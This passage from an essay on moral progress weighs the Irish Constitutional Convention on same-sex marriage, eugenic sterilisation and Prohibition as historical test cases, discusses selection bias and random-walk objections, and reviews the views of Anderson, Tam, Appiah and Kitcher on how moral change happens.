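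A polling company chose 66 citizens for the convention at random from the electoral register, balancing them by sex, age, region and class. Political parties nominated 33 politicians, four of them from the Northern Ireland Assembly, and Tom Arnold, who had run a charity, chaired the meetings. The members considered same-sex marriage on 13 and 14 April 2013, after receiving over 1,000 submissions from the public. The Convention on the Constitution (2013) published a detailed report of the discussion, so its reasoning is much easier to judge than that of Lowther's conference.

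Lawyers first explained how the constitution protected marriage and what other countries had done. Jim Sheehan, a family therapist, then reviewed the research on children with gay parents. The American Psychological Association had found no study in which such children were worse off in any significant respect. An Irish High Court judge had been less convinced in 2006, because most of the studies were small and recent. Sheehan thought the evidence pointed in one direction but did not settle the matter. He added that waiting for better studies would not remove every difficulty, because even a long-term study of Irish children would compare families whose parents could marry with families whose parents could not.

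Each side's advocates then had half an hour. A Catholic bishop spoke against the change, and members also heard from adult children of same-sex couples and from a gay man who opposed same-sex marriage. Between presentations, members talked in small groups and reported back to the whole room. Good Authority's *The Irish vote for marriage equality started at a constitutional convention* describes an expectation, absent in parliament, that people would be prepared to change their minds. They had little time to do so, since the three rounds of small-group discussion cannot have taken more than about four hours altogether.

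Supporters argued mostly from equality, and some hoped a change would reduce the bullying of young gay people. Opponents worried about children, religious schools and moving too fast when Ireland had only recently introduced civil partnerships. Some members wanted better legal recognition short of marriage, but they could not agree on its form in the time they had. On the Sunday, 79 members voted for same-sex marriage and 19 against, with one expressing no opinion. They also voted, by 78 to 17, that the amendment should require parliament to legislate rather than merely allow it to.

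### What the Convention added

Irish opinion had been changing for decades before the 66 citizens were chosen. *Understanding the 2015 Marriage Referendum in Ireland* (Elkink, Farrell and colleagues, 2015) traces the change through earlier referendums. Two-thirds of voters supported a constitutional ban on abortion in 1983, and nearly two-thirds rejected divorce in 1986, but in 1995 voters accepted divorce by about 9,000 votes. Gay Irish people had also been campaigning for a long time, with some funding. *The Path to Marriage Equality In Ireland* (Parker, 2017), a case study for the foundation Atlantic Philanthropies, reports that the foundation spent more than €63 million on human rights in Ireland between 2004 and 2012, including the rights of gay people.

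Polls found that 63 per cent of the public would vote for same-sex marriage in 2008 and 75 per cent in late 2012, according to Joe.My.God.'s *IRELAND*. A campaign group commissioned the later poll, so it may slightly overstate support. Even so, the Convention's vote was only about five points higher than that poll. A random sample of 99 people would quite often differ from the public by that much by chance, and a third of the members were politicians, who were not chosen at random. If the members started out with roughly the public's views, the weekend did little to change the overall balance. Some may have changed their minds in opposite directions, which a single ballot cannot show. The law blog I-CONnect called the vote "not unexpected" at the time.

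Elkink and colleagues think the Convention mattered more to politicians. Enda Kenny, the prime minister, was socially conservative and had avoided giving an opinion on same-sex marriage, but he quickly endorsed it after such a lopsided and well-publicised vote. He could easily have put off a referendum, since the coalition's programme did not promise one. Every party had members in the Convention, so none of them tried to profit from opposing its recommendation. Campaigners and ministers also got to rehearse the arguments and see how ordinary people reacted to them. In *The legalisation of same-sex marriage in Ireland was a triumph*, Harris (2015) credits deliberative democracy with part of the victory. Harris and two of Elkink's co-authors had worked on the Convention's academic team, so they knew it well and had some reason to think highly of it. But Elkink and colleagues' account of Kenny's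 change of position is plausible even if the Convention persuaded no voters.

On 22 May 2015, 62 per cent of voters approved same-sex marriage, on a turnout of 60.5 per cent, the highest for an Irish referendum in twenty years. Supporters had canvassed door to door on a scale unusual for a referendum, and newspapers reported 60,000 new registrations. Elkink and colleagues found that canvassing affected turnout more than vote choice. They also found large differences between generations, but Reidy, Elkink and colleagues (2015) conclude in *Young people voted in droves for marriage equality in Ireland* that the amendment would have passed without young voters.

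It is harder to tell whether knowing about the Convention influenced voters. Elkink and colleagues expected that it would, and tested this with a survey taken after the referendum. But they also expected poorly informed voters to be more likely to vote no, so people who had heard of the Convention might have been more likely to vote yes anyway. The 2018 abortion referendum followed the recommendation of another such body, the Citizens' Assembly, and research on it has a similar problem. Walsh cites a finding that voters who had heard of the Assembly were more likely to vote for change, but people who follow politics closely enough to have heard of it may have been more liberal to begin with.

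A second vote on the same day suggests that the Convention's approval had little influence by itself. The Referendum Commission's *Report on the referendums on marriage and on the age of presidential candidates* (2023) records that voters also decided whether to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates. The Convention had narrowly favoured this, but 73 per cent of voters rejected it. They may not have cared much about the question, and hardly anyone campaigned on it. Still, they followed the Convention only on marriage, where public opinion had already changed.

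Australia reached nearly the same result on marriage without such a body. Its governing coalition was also divided, and after the Senate blocked a compulsory national vote, the government had the statistics bureau post a survey form to every voter in 2017. Almost 80 per cent returned it, and 61.6 per cent of them supported same-sex marriage. Parliament changed the law that December. No panel of citizens had heard evidence first, though Australians had been arguing about the subject for more than a decade and had seen Ireland and the United States legalise same-sex marriage. Australia's result shows that a public vote on same-sex marriage could succeed by a similar margin without a convention. But one comparison between two countries can't show that the Irish Convention made no difference. Ireland was the more Catholic country and voted two years earlier, so it might have fallen short of 62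 per cent without the Convention.

The British and Irish cases offer little evidence that a convened body formed new values. In both countries, much of the public and of parliament already favoured the reform. The convened body gave reluctant leaders a way to accept it, which still mattered a good deal to the people waiting for it.

### A narrow question and little time

An advocate of the long reflection could fairly reply that neither body tested anything like it. Lowther's members spent two days voting on women's suffrage, as one item in a search for an electoral law that all parties could accept. The Irish members had a weekend to consider a yes-or-no question. Several of them wanted to discuss whether the constitution should recognise other kinds of family, such as unmarried couples and single parents with their children, but the members kept this off the ballot because their terms of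 reference mentioned only same-sex marriage. Some also said that a weekend was too short to work out how to protect religious freedom. The Citizens' Assembly later had five weekends for abortion, still far less than the 10,000 years MacAskill had in mind for the long reflection.

More time would not have been enough by itself, since the Commons rejected abolition of the slave trade in 1791 after three years of official inquiries. A freer choice of questions would not have been enough either. The Irish Convention could add subjects once it had finished the government's list, and it chose economic, social and cultural rights, such as housing and health care. Eighty-five per cent of its members voted to strengthen these rights in the constitution, a larger majority than for same-sex marriage, though 43 per cent wanted somebody else to study the implications first. The government worried about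 the cost and about giving judges power over public spending. It proposed sending the report to a parliamentary committee, which had held no hearings on it by the time Walsh wrote in 2020.

Walsh counts 28 recommendations by the Convention and the Citizens' Assembly that would have required a constitutional amendment. Three led to amendments, on same-sex marriage, blasphemy and abortion. In her view, recommendations succeeded when the public already had some interest in the change and the parliamentary majority had no deep objection to it. An unwelcome answer from a long reflection would be similarly hard to put into effect, unless those who convened the reflection had given up the power to ignore its answer.

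## Eugenics and Prohibition: similar movements now judged mistaken

Churches, women's organisations and reforming politicians used petitions and other methods to help end slavery and win women the vote. In the early twentieth century, many of the same kinds of people used similar methods to ban alcohol and to stop people they considered unfit from having children. Some people supported several of these causes. Nellie McClung helped women win the vote in Manitoba, which in 1916 became the first Canadian province to grant it. She also campaigned for prohibition, and later supported the 1928 law under which Alberta sterilised patients in its mental hospitals.

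### Eugenics in the United States

Eugenics was the attempt to improve a population by controlling who had children. Its supporters believed that people inherited low intelligence, madness and criminality, and that people with these traits were having too many children. The British scientist Francis Galton started the movement, but its best-funded branch was American, with money from Carnegie and Rockefeller institutions. *A Human Being, and Not a Mere Social Factor* (Leon 2004) traces American eugenics to campaigns for sexual morality and to Progressivism, the broad reform movement of the time. Eugenics attracted radicals as well as conservatives, and women's organisations gave it considerable support. Many Protestant clergy also joined, and in 1926 the American Eugenics Society held a competition for the best sermon on the subject.

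Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907, and 23 state legislatures had passed one by 1927. For years these laws had little effect. Courts struck down seven of them between 1913 and 1918, and Indiana's in 1921, according to the University of Vermont. Lombardo estimates in *Eugenic Sterilization Laws* that doctors had sterilised about 3,000 Americans against their will by 1924, 2,500 of them in California.

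Harry Laughlin of the Eugenics Record Office in New York wrote a model sterilization law for states to copy. It covered the "socially inadequate", which he said included orphans, tramps and paupers. Virginia adopted a version in 1924, partly to save money on its crowded institutions and partly to protect doctors from malpractice suits. To test the law in court, officials chose Carrie Buck, a 17-year-old in the Virginia Colony for the Epileptic and Feebleminded, where her mother already lived. "Feebleminded" was a loose label that officials often applied to people who were poor, had broken the law or had a child outside marriage. Buck had a baby, Vivian, and said that her foster parents' nephew had raped her. A sociologist and a nurse examined Vivian and decided that she was "not quite normal", so officials could claim three generations of inherited defect.

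In *Buck v. Bell*, the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilisation law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes (1927) compared sterilisation to compulsory vaccination. He reasoned that since the nation sometimes asked its best citizens to give their lives, it could ask a smaller sacrifice of those who "sap the strength of the State". He also praised Virginia's procedures, which gave a patient a guardian, a hearing and a right of appeal.

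Those protections were worthless to Buck because, as Lombardo recounts, her own lawyer was conspiring with the Colony's lawyer to get the law upheld. Same-sex couples in Hawaii could use a court to make the state give its reasons, but Buck went through every stage of a legal hearing without anyone really arguing her side. Chief Justice William Howard Taft knew that the case troubled some of his colleagues and, according to Thompson's *Silent Protest* (2004), suggested that Holmes describe Virginia's precautions fully to lessen the shock. Only Pierce Butler, the one Catholic on the Court, dissented, and he gave no reasons. Buck's daughter, Vivian, later made her school's honour roll.

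### The objectors

Catholics provided much of the organised opposition. But in 1911 some Catholic theologians argued that the state could sterilise criminals to protect society, and it was only by the 1920s that most had turned against it. John A. Ryan, a priest and political theorist, wrote that "the welfare of the race" was either an empty phrase or meant the welfare of a fortunate majority who did not want to help support the rest. Campaigners argued more from weaknesses in the science and the unfairness of the procedures when they addressed legislators, most of whom were not Catholic. Leon notes that Pope Pius XI condemned eugenic sterilisation in December 1930.

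Catholics opposed sterilisation laws most successfully where they had the most votes. Slightly more than half of them lived in six states, of which only New York and New Jersey passed such laws. Courts struck down both laws, and neither state managed to pass another. Elsewhere Catholics were often too few to win, and their opponents had the prestige of science. The Church also condemned contraception on similar grounds, which probably made it easier for other Americans to dismiss its objections to sterilisation as dogma.

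In 1942 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law for sterilising repeat offenders, because it applied to a man who had stolen chickens three times but not to one who had embezzled three times. The Court did not overrule *Buck v. Bell*, and never has. By 1942 Nazi Germany had sterilised several hundred thousand people under a law based partly on Laughlin's model. American sterilisations continued anyway. Thompson puts the number at more than 27,000 by 1938, and Lombardo puts the eventual total at more than 60,000, so over half took place after 1938.

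*Eugenics and Involuntary Sterilization* (2015) describes how, from the late 1930s, supporters gave a new reason for sterilization, that it protected vulnerable women from unwanted pregnancy. In some states the number of sterilizations rose during the 1950s and 1960s, according to The Conversation's *Forced sterilization policies in the US targeted minorities and those with disabilities*. North Carolina's programme lasted until 1977 (according to the introduction to one edition of Holmes's opinion), 70 years after Indiana's first law.

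### Sweden

Sweden's parliament passed sterilisation laws in 1934 and 1941 with support from nearly every party. Doctors reported almost 63,000 sterilisations between 1935 and 1975, but this widely quoted figure includes many that people wanted. *Steriliseringsfrågan i Sverige 1935–1975*, published in 2000 by a government inquiry (1997 års steriliseringsutredning), classified 1,074 applications and estimated from them that about 31,000 of the operations were voluntary and about 21,000 were forced or nearly so. An official might, for example, refuse to let a woman leave an institution or have an abortion unless she agreed to be sterilised. Nearly 6,000 more people consented after persuasion or pressure. The researchers judged consent from official files, so these estimates are approximate.

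In 1947 Sweden's parliamentary ombudsman, who investigates complaints against officials, criticised institutions for making sterilisation a condition of discharge. Neither parliament nor the government visibly responded. The head of the country's institute for race biology had already doubted the scientific case, but the national medical board kept telling doctors that sterilising the "feebleminded" would greatly reduce their number within a couple of generations, and it left this advice in place until 1975. The Swedish Society of Medicine had resisted eugenic grounds for sterilisation around 1930, but softened later in the decade amid alarm about the falling birth rate, though it had no new evidence. The bishops of the Church of Sweden accepted the law in 1951, while warning that officials had made serious mistakes.

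Coercion declined during the 1950s as doctors, nurses and the public slowly changed their views, helped by a press scandal over one institution. Parliament replaced the law in 1975. Some of those sterilised wrote to the medical board to complain or to ask whether surgeons could reverse the operation, and usually got a standard reply. They received compensation only after the journalist Maciej Zaremba wrote about them in 1997, according to the Eugenics Archive. The Los Angeles Times' *Payments to Forcibly Sterilized Don't End Shame in Sweden* (1999) reports that the first 200 or so cheques, each for over $22,000, went out in 1999. Almost 1,600 people eventually received payments, fewer than a tenth of the estimated 21,000.

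### Prohibition

Prohibition had much more popular support than eugenics. The campaign against alcohol drew on the same evangelical churches that had opposed slavery, and the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison had once edited a temperance newspaper. Its supporters were right that drink did great harm, particularly to drinkers' families.

From the 1890s the Anti-Saloon League organised through Protestant congregations and backed any candidate of either party who would vote against alcohol, even if he drank it himself. By 1917 about half the states had their own bans. The new federal income tax had made the government less dependent on taxing liquor, and war with Germany discredited the brewers, many of whom had German names. Congress approved the Eighteenth Amendment in December 1917, and all but two of the 48 states eventually ratified it. From January 1920 nobody could legally make, transport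 or sell alcoholic drinks. Suffragists had much more difficulty finding the thirty-sixth state they needed to ratify the Nineteenth Amendment in the summer of 1920, so the size of a majority is a poor guide to whether people will later judge a reform wise.

The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that drinking fell to about 30 per cent of its pre-Prohibition level, then recovered to 60 or 70 per cent within several years. Gangs supplied much of the alcohol and bribed the police. Pauline Sabin, a prominent Republican who had supported Prohibition for the sake of her sons, founded a women's organisation against it in 1929 and soon claimed over a million members. This deprived Prohibition's supporters of one of their best arguments, that they spoke for wives and mothers.

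President Hoover appointed a commission to study Prohibition. In 1931 it reported that enforcement was failing but opposed repeal, although most of its members wrote separate statements asking for some change. A senator who had sponsored the amendment said that repeal had as much chance as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. The Depression made the lost taxes and brewing jobs much harder to ignore. Some wealthy opponents of Prohibition also hoped that liquor taxes would replace taxes on their incomes. In 1933 the states elected conventions to decide on repeal, and nearly three-quarters of voters chose delegates who favoured it. The delegates had promised their votes in advance, so the conventions were a formality. Prohibition ended that December, less than 14 years after it began.

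### Why one mistake lasted so much longer

Drinkers lived in every constituency, and most adult drinkers could vote. They could also break the law until politicians changed it. Few people facing sterilisation could do either. Carrie Buck was too young to vote, and many others were in institutions or under the legal control of a guardian. In Sweden from the 1960s, immigrant workers made up 12 per cent of the women sterilised but only 4 per cent of the population, and foreigners could not vote in national elections.

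Still, the right to vote cannot be the whole explanation. Women made up 93 per cent of those sterilised in Sweden, and Swedish women had voted since 1921. The label "feebleminded" may have done more damage than the lack of a vote, because it gave officials a reason to disregard what the person said. Similarly, courts in the American South had not let enslaved people testify against white people.

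Britain's experience suggests that political power mattered. In 1931 the House of Commons refused to consider a bill for voluntary sterilisation, which many Labour members suspected would be used against the poor. By then the poor could vote and had a party to represent them. An official committee recommended voluntary sterilisation in 1934, but the government ignored the recommendation. Parliament, with its party interests, was therefore more cautious than the committee convened to study the question.

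Prohibition's failures were also easier to see. Anyone could smell the drink or read about the shootings, whereas eugenicists promised results that would take generations, so no one could check whether their programme was working. The government also stood to gain money from repeal, while most voters stood to gain nothing from ending sterilisation. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, but all of them would help a mistake last longer when the people it harms cannot get others to pay attention.

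### Choosing the cases

Eugenics and Prohibition weaken the reassurance that abolition, women's suffrage and same-sex marriage offer about moral change. Picking those three because they turned out well creates a selection effect, a false impression of how such movements tend to end.

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, shows how serious the problem is. Suppose that *T* is the theory that undirected change tends to improve values, and *N* is the theory that it has no such tendency. Then

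odds of *T* against *N* afterwards = odds before × P(evidence if *T*) / P(evidence if *N*).

If someone picks only changes that turned out well, all the examples will be good under either theory. The probability of seeing only good examples is 1 under both, so they don't change the odds between the theories. Adding eugenics and Prohibition doesn't fix this, because they were chosen as failures, and so the five cases can't show that three in five moral movements are right.

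Hand-picked cases can still show what is possible. Britons petitioned against the slave trade on behalf of strangers, and educated, public-spirited people campaigned for eugenics, which was cruel. In *Vindicating Moral Progress?* (Blog of the APA, 2021), the philosopher Charlie Blunden describes a proposal by Dan Lowe that depends on such cases. Lowe would start with a change that almost everyone now accepts, such as abolition, and identify the conditions that led people to the right belief. Beliefs formed in similar conditions would then deserve more trust. The proposal is reasonable, but it also needs cases in which people reached the wrong belief. If churches, petitions and expert testimony also accompanied eugenics or Prohibition, we learn little about when to trust a moral movement by finding them behind abolition.

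### Would a random walk look like progress?

A fictional character in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008) raises the more radical objection that even a complete list of moral changes would look like progress to people who hold the values it ends with. If people judge the past by how far it differs from the present, values that change without any direction will still seem to have improved.

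To see why, suppose that each generation's values move by a random step, with no preferred direction, and that the average squared size of a step is *s*². The average squared distance between today's values and those of *k* generations ago is then

*k* × *s*².

Our views differ a lot from those of people ten generations ago but only a little from those of people one generation ago, so the past seems to have been moving toward our views all along. People in 1800 could have drawn the same flattering conclusion about their own views, and people in 2200 will too, however values change in the meantime.

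Yudkowsky considers the reply that we don't think we're perfect. He can imagine, for instance, a future civilisation that counts chimpanzees as people and condemns us for how we treated them. But he concedes that this doesn't prove past changes were improvements. Someone can expect progress to continue and still be wrong to think there has been any so far.

One of his readers proposed counting reversals. A random walk should reverse direction about half the time, so ten successive steps would all go the same way only 1 time in 512. Abolition and women's suffrage do well on this test. Napoleon restored slavery in 1802 and Congress took the vote from Utah's women in 1887, but such reversals were rare and temporary. Same-sex marriage is too recent for the test to show much, as the reader's warning about recent changes implies.

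A consistent direction is good evidence against a pure random walk, though not as strong as it looks, because countries copied one another's decisions. It is much weaker evidence of improvement. The number of American states with sterilisation laws rose from one in 1907 to about thirty in the late 1930s, despite several defeats in court, so someone counting reversals in 1937 might have concluded that eugenics was progress. Another reader suggested that technology had pushed values in a steady direction and that later technology might reverse it, so that slavery could return, for example, if someone invented perfect mind control.

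The testimony of the people affected is a better test, because it does not depend on how close the past was to the present. Enslaved people ran away and rebelled, and women signed petitions for the vote, long before most of those in power agreed with them. People complained about forced sterilisation in the 1950s, so the test would have condemned it at the time, while allowing for the many Swedes who chose the operation and were content with it. The test is less clear on Prohibition, because drinkers and drinkers' wives had opposing complaints. It also cannot help with animals or future generations, or persuade a sceptic who denies that everyone's complaints count.

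Finally, few people who have lived under both arrangements want to go back. The people of Saint-Domingue fought a French army rather than return to slavery, and women have seldom campaigned to give up the vote once they had it. American voters did want to go back after living under Prohibition, so this test can identify a mistake. But only people who lived through a change can make the comparison, and it must come from those who bore the harm. Many former slaveholders would have restored slavery, and most Swedes lived with forced sterilisation for decades without noticing it. Even those who bore the harm may give misleading answers. In the 1930s, government interviewers spoke to more than 2,000 Americans who had been born into slavery, and some remembered it kindly. Many of those interviewed were hungry, and most of the interviewers were white southerners, to whom it was risky to say anything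 else.

Blunden discusses another reply, from the philosopher Nicholas Smyth, about the conditions in which people form their beliefs. Surveys in almost 100 countries show more support for personal freedom and equal opportunity where people are richer, better educated and better connected to one another. Smyth argues that these conditions help people find the truth in science and mathematics, so they probably help in ethics too. Eugenics is a difficult counterexample because it flourished in universities and in some of the world's most prosperous societies, among people with every advantage Smyth lists. Education did not prevent this error, though it may still help people correct it.

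### What an unbiased sample would need

A fair test would begin with a list of movements chosen without regard to their results. The list could include every cause that drew more than a certain number of petitions to the British Parliament in the nineteenth century. That would bring in campaigns for stricter Sunday observance, against compulsory vaccination and against rights for Catholics, as well as good causes that failed and are now almost forgotten. Petitions would miss changes that happened without a campaign, such as the decline of duelling, so the list would need a second source, perhaps changes in the law or in what newspapers condemned.

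Researchers would then have to decide what counts as an improvement before looking at the outcomes. They could ask whether the people subject to a practice objected to it, and let judges with different moral views score the answers without knowing which side won. They would also need to count how many people each movement had helped or harmed after a fixed period, such as fifty years. Otherwise Prohibition and forced sterilisation would each count as one corrected mistake, even though forced sterilisation lasted five times as long and left its victims unable to have children.

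Researchers would need about fifty independent movements to distinguish a process that gets seven changes in ten right from one that gets only half right, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Thirty-three states passing versions of the same sterilisation law would count as closer to one independent movement than to thirty-three.

Even then, the judges could not mark down an error they all shared. Hardly anyone in Sweden had argued about sterilisation, for example. The Swedish inquiry asked which present practices people would find incomprehensible in 40 or 50 years. It suggested several, including prenatal testing and the compulsory treatment of the mentally ill, but noted that people already argue openly about all of them.

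## What did the work: argument, interest or struggle?

The table below grades eight possible causes of the main changes. "Strong" means there is good evidence that the cause contributed a great deal, and "partial" means it helped somewhat or only in some places. "Opposed" means it mostly held the change back, and "absent" means no good evidence shows it mattered. Activism includes revolts and escapes by enslaved people.

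| Cause | British slave trade, 1807 | British colonial slavery, 1833 | American slavery, 1865 | Women's vote in New Zealand, Britain and the US | Swiss women's vote, 1971 | Same-sex marriage in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activism | strong | strong | partial | strong | partial | strong |
| Religion | strong | strong | partial | partial | partial | opposed |
| Economic change | opposed | partial | opposed | partial | partial | absent |
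| War | partial | absent | strong | partial | absent | absent |
| Party interest | strong | partial | partial | strong | absent | partial |
| Courts | partial | absent | opposed | opposed | opposed | strong |
| Generational turnover | absent | absent | absent | absent | partial | partial |
| Convened bodies | partial | absent | absent | partial | absent | absent |

Religion has both helped and hindered moral change. Quakers and Dissenters gave British antislavery much of its money and energy, while churches led much of the American opposition to same-sex marriage. Churches have meeting places, funds and members used to acting together, which help whatever cause the members take up. Doctrine affects which causes they choose. No church required its members to own slaves, so a Christian could oppose slavery without giving up any belief, but many churches taught that sex between men was a sin.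 New Humanist points out that even in the dispute over slavery, religious arguments were central to both sides.

Economic change counts as "opposed" in 1807 and 1865 because growing markets for sugar and cotton had made slavery more profitable. War with France delayed the ban on the slave trade for years, then helped ministers pass it. American judges brought same-sex marriage to most states. But in 1857 the Supreme Court had ruled that Congress could not keep slavery out of the territories, and American and Swiss judges rejected women's claims to the vote. Parliament's inquiries into the slave trade are rated only "partial" because they both helped the campaign and delayed the ban. Nobody surveyed public opinion before the twentieth century, so turnover may have mattered more in the early cases than the rating "absent" implies.

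Activism is the only cause that was present in all three cases and never worked against the change. But eugenics and Prohibition had energetic campaigns too, and people easily forget changes that happened without one. Judging whether activism makes a change more trustworthy requires knowing how it affected people's beliefs and conduct, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Anderson: resistance as a correction for bias

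Elizabeth Anderson (2023) argues in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* that we can recognise moral progress, without assuming in advance that the present is better, by judging how people arrived at a new norm. If they did so by reducing their biases, or by trying a new way of living and seeing how it went, that is a reason to think the norm is an improvement. Doctors trust a drug more after a blinded trial for a similar reason, although a trial can still give the wrong answer.

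In a podcast interview, the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson starts from the claim that the rules of right and wrong are those that everyone living under them could accept. What people can accept is partly a question of fact, so nobody can settle it just by thinking hard. Philosophers are badly placed to try, since they are few and quite unlike the rest of humanity.

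She then argues that power distorts moral reasoning. People who can impose their wishes on others easily mistake what they want for what is right, because nobody makes them answer for it. One of her examples is Nicolas de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher who opposed slavery. Condorcet thought women should have equal rights at once because anything less violated their rights. He also thought slavery violated the rights of slaves, but he wanted to free them over several decades. The philosopher Agnes Tam writes in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* that he imagined freed slaves would form mobs and take revenge, and that their former masters could meanwhile teach them to use freedom responsibly. The two reforms differed in that slaveholders stood to lose fortunes and had the power to resist, but this doesn't seem to explain why he trusted the masters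 to teach.

If power distorts even well-meaning people's reasoning, better arguments will not be enough, because the powerful will apply any principle in their own favour. American slaveholders wrote at length that their slaves were happier than factory workers in the North. Anderson thinks the best answer was that slaves kept escaping to the North, while no free workers went south asking to become slaves.

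Her remedy is what she calls contention: protests, boycotts, strikes, escapes and other ways of refusing to live by the rules. Through contention, people show those with power over them that they do not accept the arrangement, and make it hard for the powerful to carry on as usual. Talk alone does neither, and she says southern segregationists were happy to let people talk forever. Once protests disrupted business and television showed the violence, northern companies began to press their southern department stores to desegregate.

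The department stores are an awkward example, though. Their owners changed their practices because segregation had become bad for business, and they may not have changed their views. Their concession shows that the pressure worked, but not that anyone became less biased.

Anderson's evidence from the years after emancipation is better, because the arguments against slavery had left open what should replace it. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) treats Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as experiments in answering that question. Many white abolitionists had expected freed people to keep working long hours on plantations, but for wages. Many freed people preferred to grow food for themselves, recover from their injuries and spend time with their families. White people reckoned that food production had declined, and they took this and the shorter hours as signs that black people were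 not fit for freedom. Yet they admired a man who was his own boss, which is what the freed people were trying to be. Anderson concludes that in all three countries freed people won more freedom by contesting the terms of work than the abolitionists' principles would have given them, and that they partly corrected racist beliefs about black people.

But people can misread an experiment, as the white observers did, as easily as they can misapply a principle. Anderson therefore requires everyone affected to help design the experiment and interpret the results. Eugenics failed this condition because officials had already decided that the people they sterilised were not competent to judge.

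### Honour and the people who already knew

Tam thinks Anderson's account fails for the British ban on the slave trade, one of its central examples. Anderson wants the oppressed to confront the powerful directly and as equals. Slaves in the colonies could not do that in Britain, where nearly all the petitioners were white. Former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano took part, but they were a small minority.

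Tam also doubts that the British public had a bias to correct. Anderson's example of someone who did is John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace". The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts that Newton had captained slave ships without moral scruples and looked back on it in horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade. Tam replies that Newton may have changed his mind before the movement began and only found the courage to say so in 1788. She accepts that men who lived off the trade probably deceived themselves, but thinks most Britons knew it was wrong and did nothing. Brown largely agrees, but Morgan does not.

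Tam argues that people go along with practices they know are wrong because their group expects them to. She takes an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Many restaurants and hotels in the segregated South could have made more money by serving black customers, but their owners feared that other whites would think them disloyal. Some of these owners later lobbied for the law that forbade them to discriminate. Neither self-interest nor moral conviction explains why they had discriminated before.

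To change such an expectation, a group's members have to argue with one another about what the group stands for, which Tam calls "We"-reasoning. In the 1780s both sides claimed to be defending British freedom. Merchants meant the freedom to trade and own property, while abolitionists meant freedom from another person's unchecked power. Lord Mansfield's 1772 ruling in favour of James Somerset helped the abolitionists because much of the public took it to mean that slavery was against English law, which was more than he had needed to decide.

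Kwame Anthony Appiah made honour central to the abolition of slavery in *The Honor Code* (2010), which also covers duelling in Britain and foot-binding in China. The arguments against all three practices were well known long before the practices ended, as Kirkus Reviews' *The Honor Code* summarises him, so new arguments cannot explain the timing. Churches called duelling immoral, Enlightenment philosophers called it irrational and governments across Europe had made it illegal, according to The Independent's *The Honour Code*. The Duke of Wellington still fought a duel in 1829, while he was prime minister, though this would have been unthinkable less than thirty years later.

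In *The Honor Code*, Appiah argues that people turned against practices such as foot-binding and slavery because they began to find them dishonourable. A group of Chinese scholars persuaded others that foot-binding made their country ridiculous. British workers, he says, came to feel that slavery insulted everyone who, like them, worked with their hands. This could help explain why so many people with no stake in the slave trade signed petitions against it, but there is little evidence about who the signers were.

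Honour may also be more a result of social change than a cause. The review of Appiah's book in The New York Review of Books connects the end of duelling with the rise of successful businessmen, a popular press and workers who could read it. Gentlemen had once needed to impress only other gentlemen, but after these changes the whole country could laugh at them.

Feelings of honour can make people act on a belief, but they do not make the belief true. Tam says that before the 1770s the slave trade was a source of national pride because it made Britain rich and glorious. Appiah discusses men in Pakistan who kill female relatives for the family's honour. He still hopes to put honour to good use, and Times Higher Education's *Unshackling a great notion* reports that he wants to "democratise" it. Putting honour to good use would require another way to tell which practices are shameful, and the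 obvious candidates are the arguments he considers insufficient.

### Kitcher: hearing the excluded sooner

Philip Kitcher agrees with Anderson that the people a practice harms have to take part in judging it, but he relies on conversation, while she relies on disruption. Kellogg sets out the eleven principles of Kitcher's method, which Kitcher calls democratic contractualism. The process begins when someone resents something that accepted morality permits. Well-informed representatives of the society's different views, who start out sympathetic to those complaining, decide which complaints are urgent. Each urgent complaint then gets its own inquiry. The perspectives of everyone affected must be represented, no proposal may conflict with the best available information, and the participants must engage with one another's concerns. A solution is justified if participants in such a conversation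 would endorse moving to it. It counts as progress if people would keep it through an endless series of further inquiries.

A method that waits for complaints will miss people who have learned to accept their exclusion. Kitcher calls this false consciousness, and *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) describes how it could mislead people even in a good conversation about the role of women. If women do not protest, men who sincerely want to sympathise with them may conclude that nothing is wrong. Kitcher therefore wants societies to review periodically which ambitions they discourage in which groups, even if nobody has objected. He would also open a separate inquiry into any idea about a group's proper place that people use as a reason to ignore its members. Officials who labelled people "feebleminded" would have had to defend the label before using it to dismiss what those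 people said.

Kellogg doubts that conversation can change habitual preferences. He thinks a conflict often has to change the terms of the debate first. His example is Jack Kevorkian, an American doctor who built a device that let patients end their own lives. For years people had argued about assisted dying abstractly, as a question of autonomy against the right to life. After Kevorkian was prosecuted, and convicted of homicide in 1999, the debate widened to medical, legal and family questions, and several places now permit assisted death under conditions. The issue is still not settled, but Kellogg thinks it has become far more stable than abortion.

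Kitcher's method also requires conditions that were largely missing. Slaveholders and slaves could not have had a sympathetic, well-informed conversation as equals, because owners who regarded slaves as equals would have had to stop owning them. The historical evidence for the method is selective too. Kitcher says that an approximation to his ideal conversation appears if we "compress the history, collapse the stereotypes, focus only on the heroes". That may be a good way to imagine a better procedure, but it leaves out the wars, the bargains and the people who heard the arguments and still voted against change.

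Kitcher has a stronger case for building institutions that hear people sooner. Ireland's Constitutional Convention came fairly close to meeting his conditions, though much of the public already agreed with its answer. Carrie Buck's hearing did not help her, because her lawyer was working for the other side. The institutions Kitcher proposes would need a way to ensure that the people they hear have honest representatives, and some power to make politicians act on their findings.

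### What moral reasoning can explain

Many philosophers and psychologists still think that moral reasoning itself drives progress. Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell, for example, emphasise consistency reasoning, in which people notice that they judge two similar cases differently, find no relevant difference between them and change one of their judgements. Fox's question to MPs about enslaved French aristocrats appealed to this kind of consistency. Kumar and Campbell also expect changes that come from good reasons to last longer than those that come from fashion or the influence of prestigious people.

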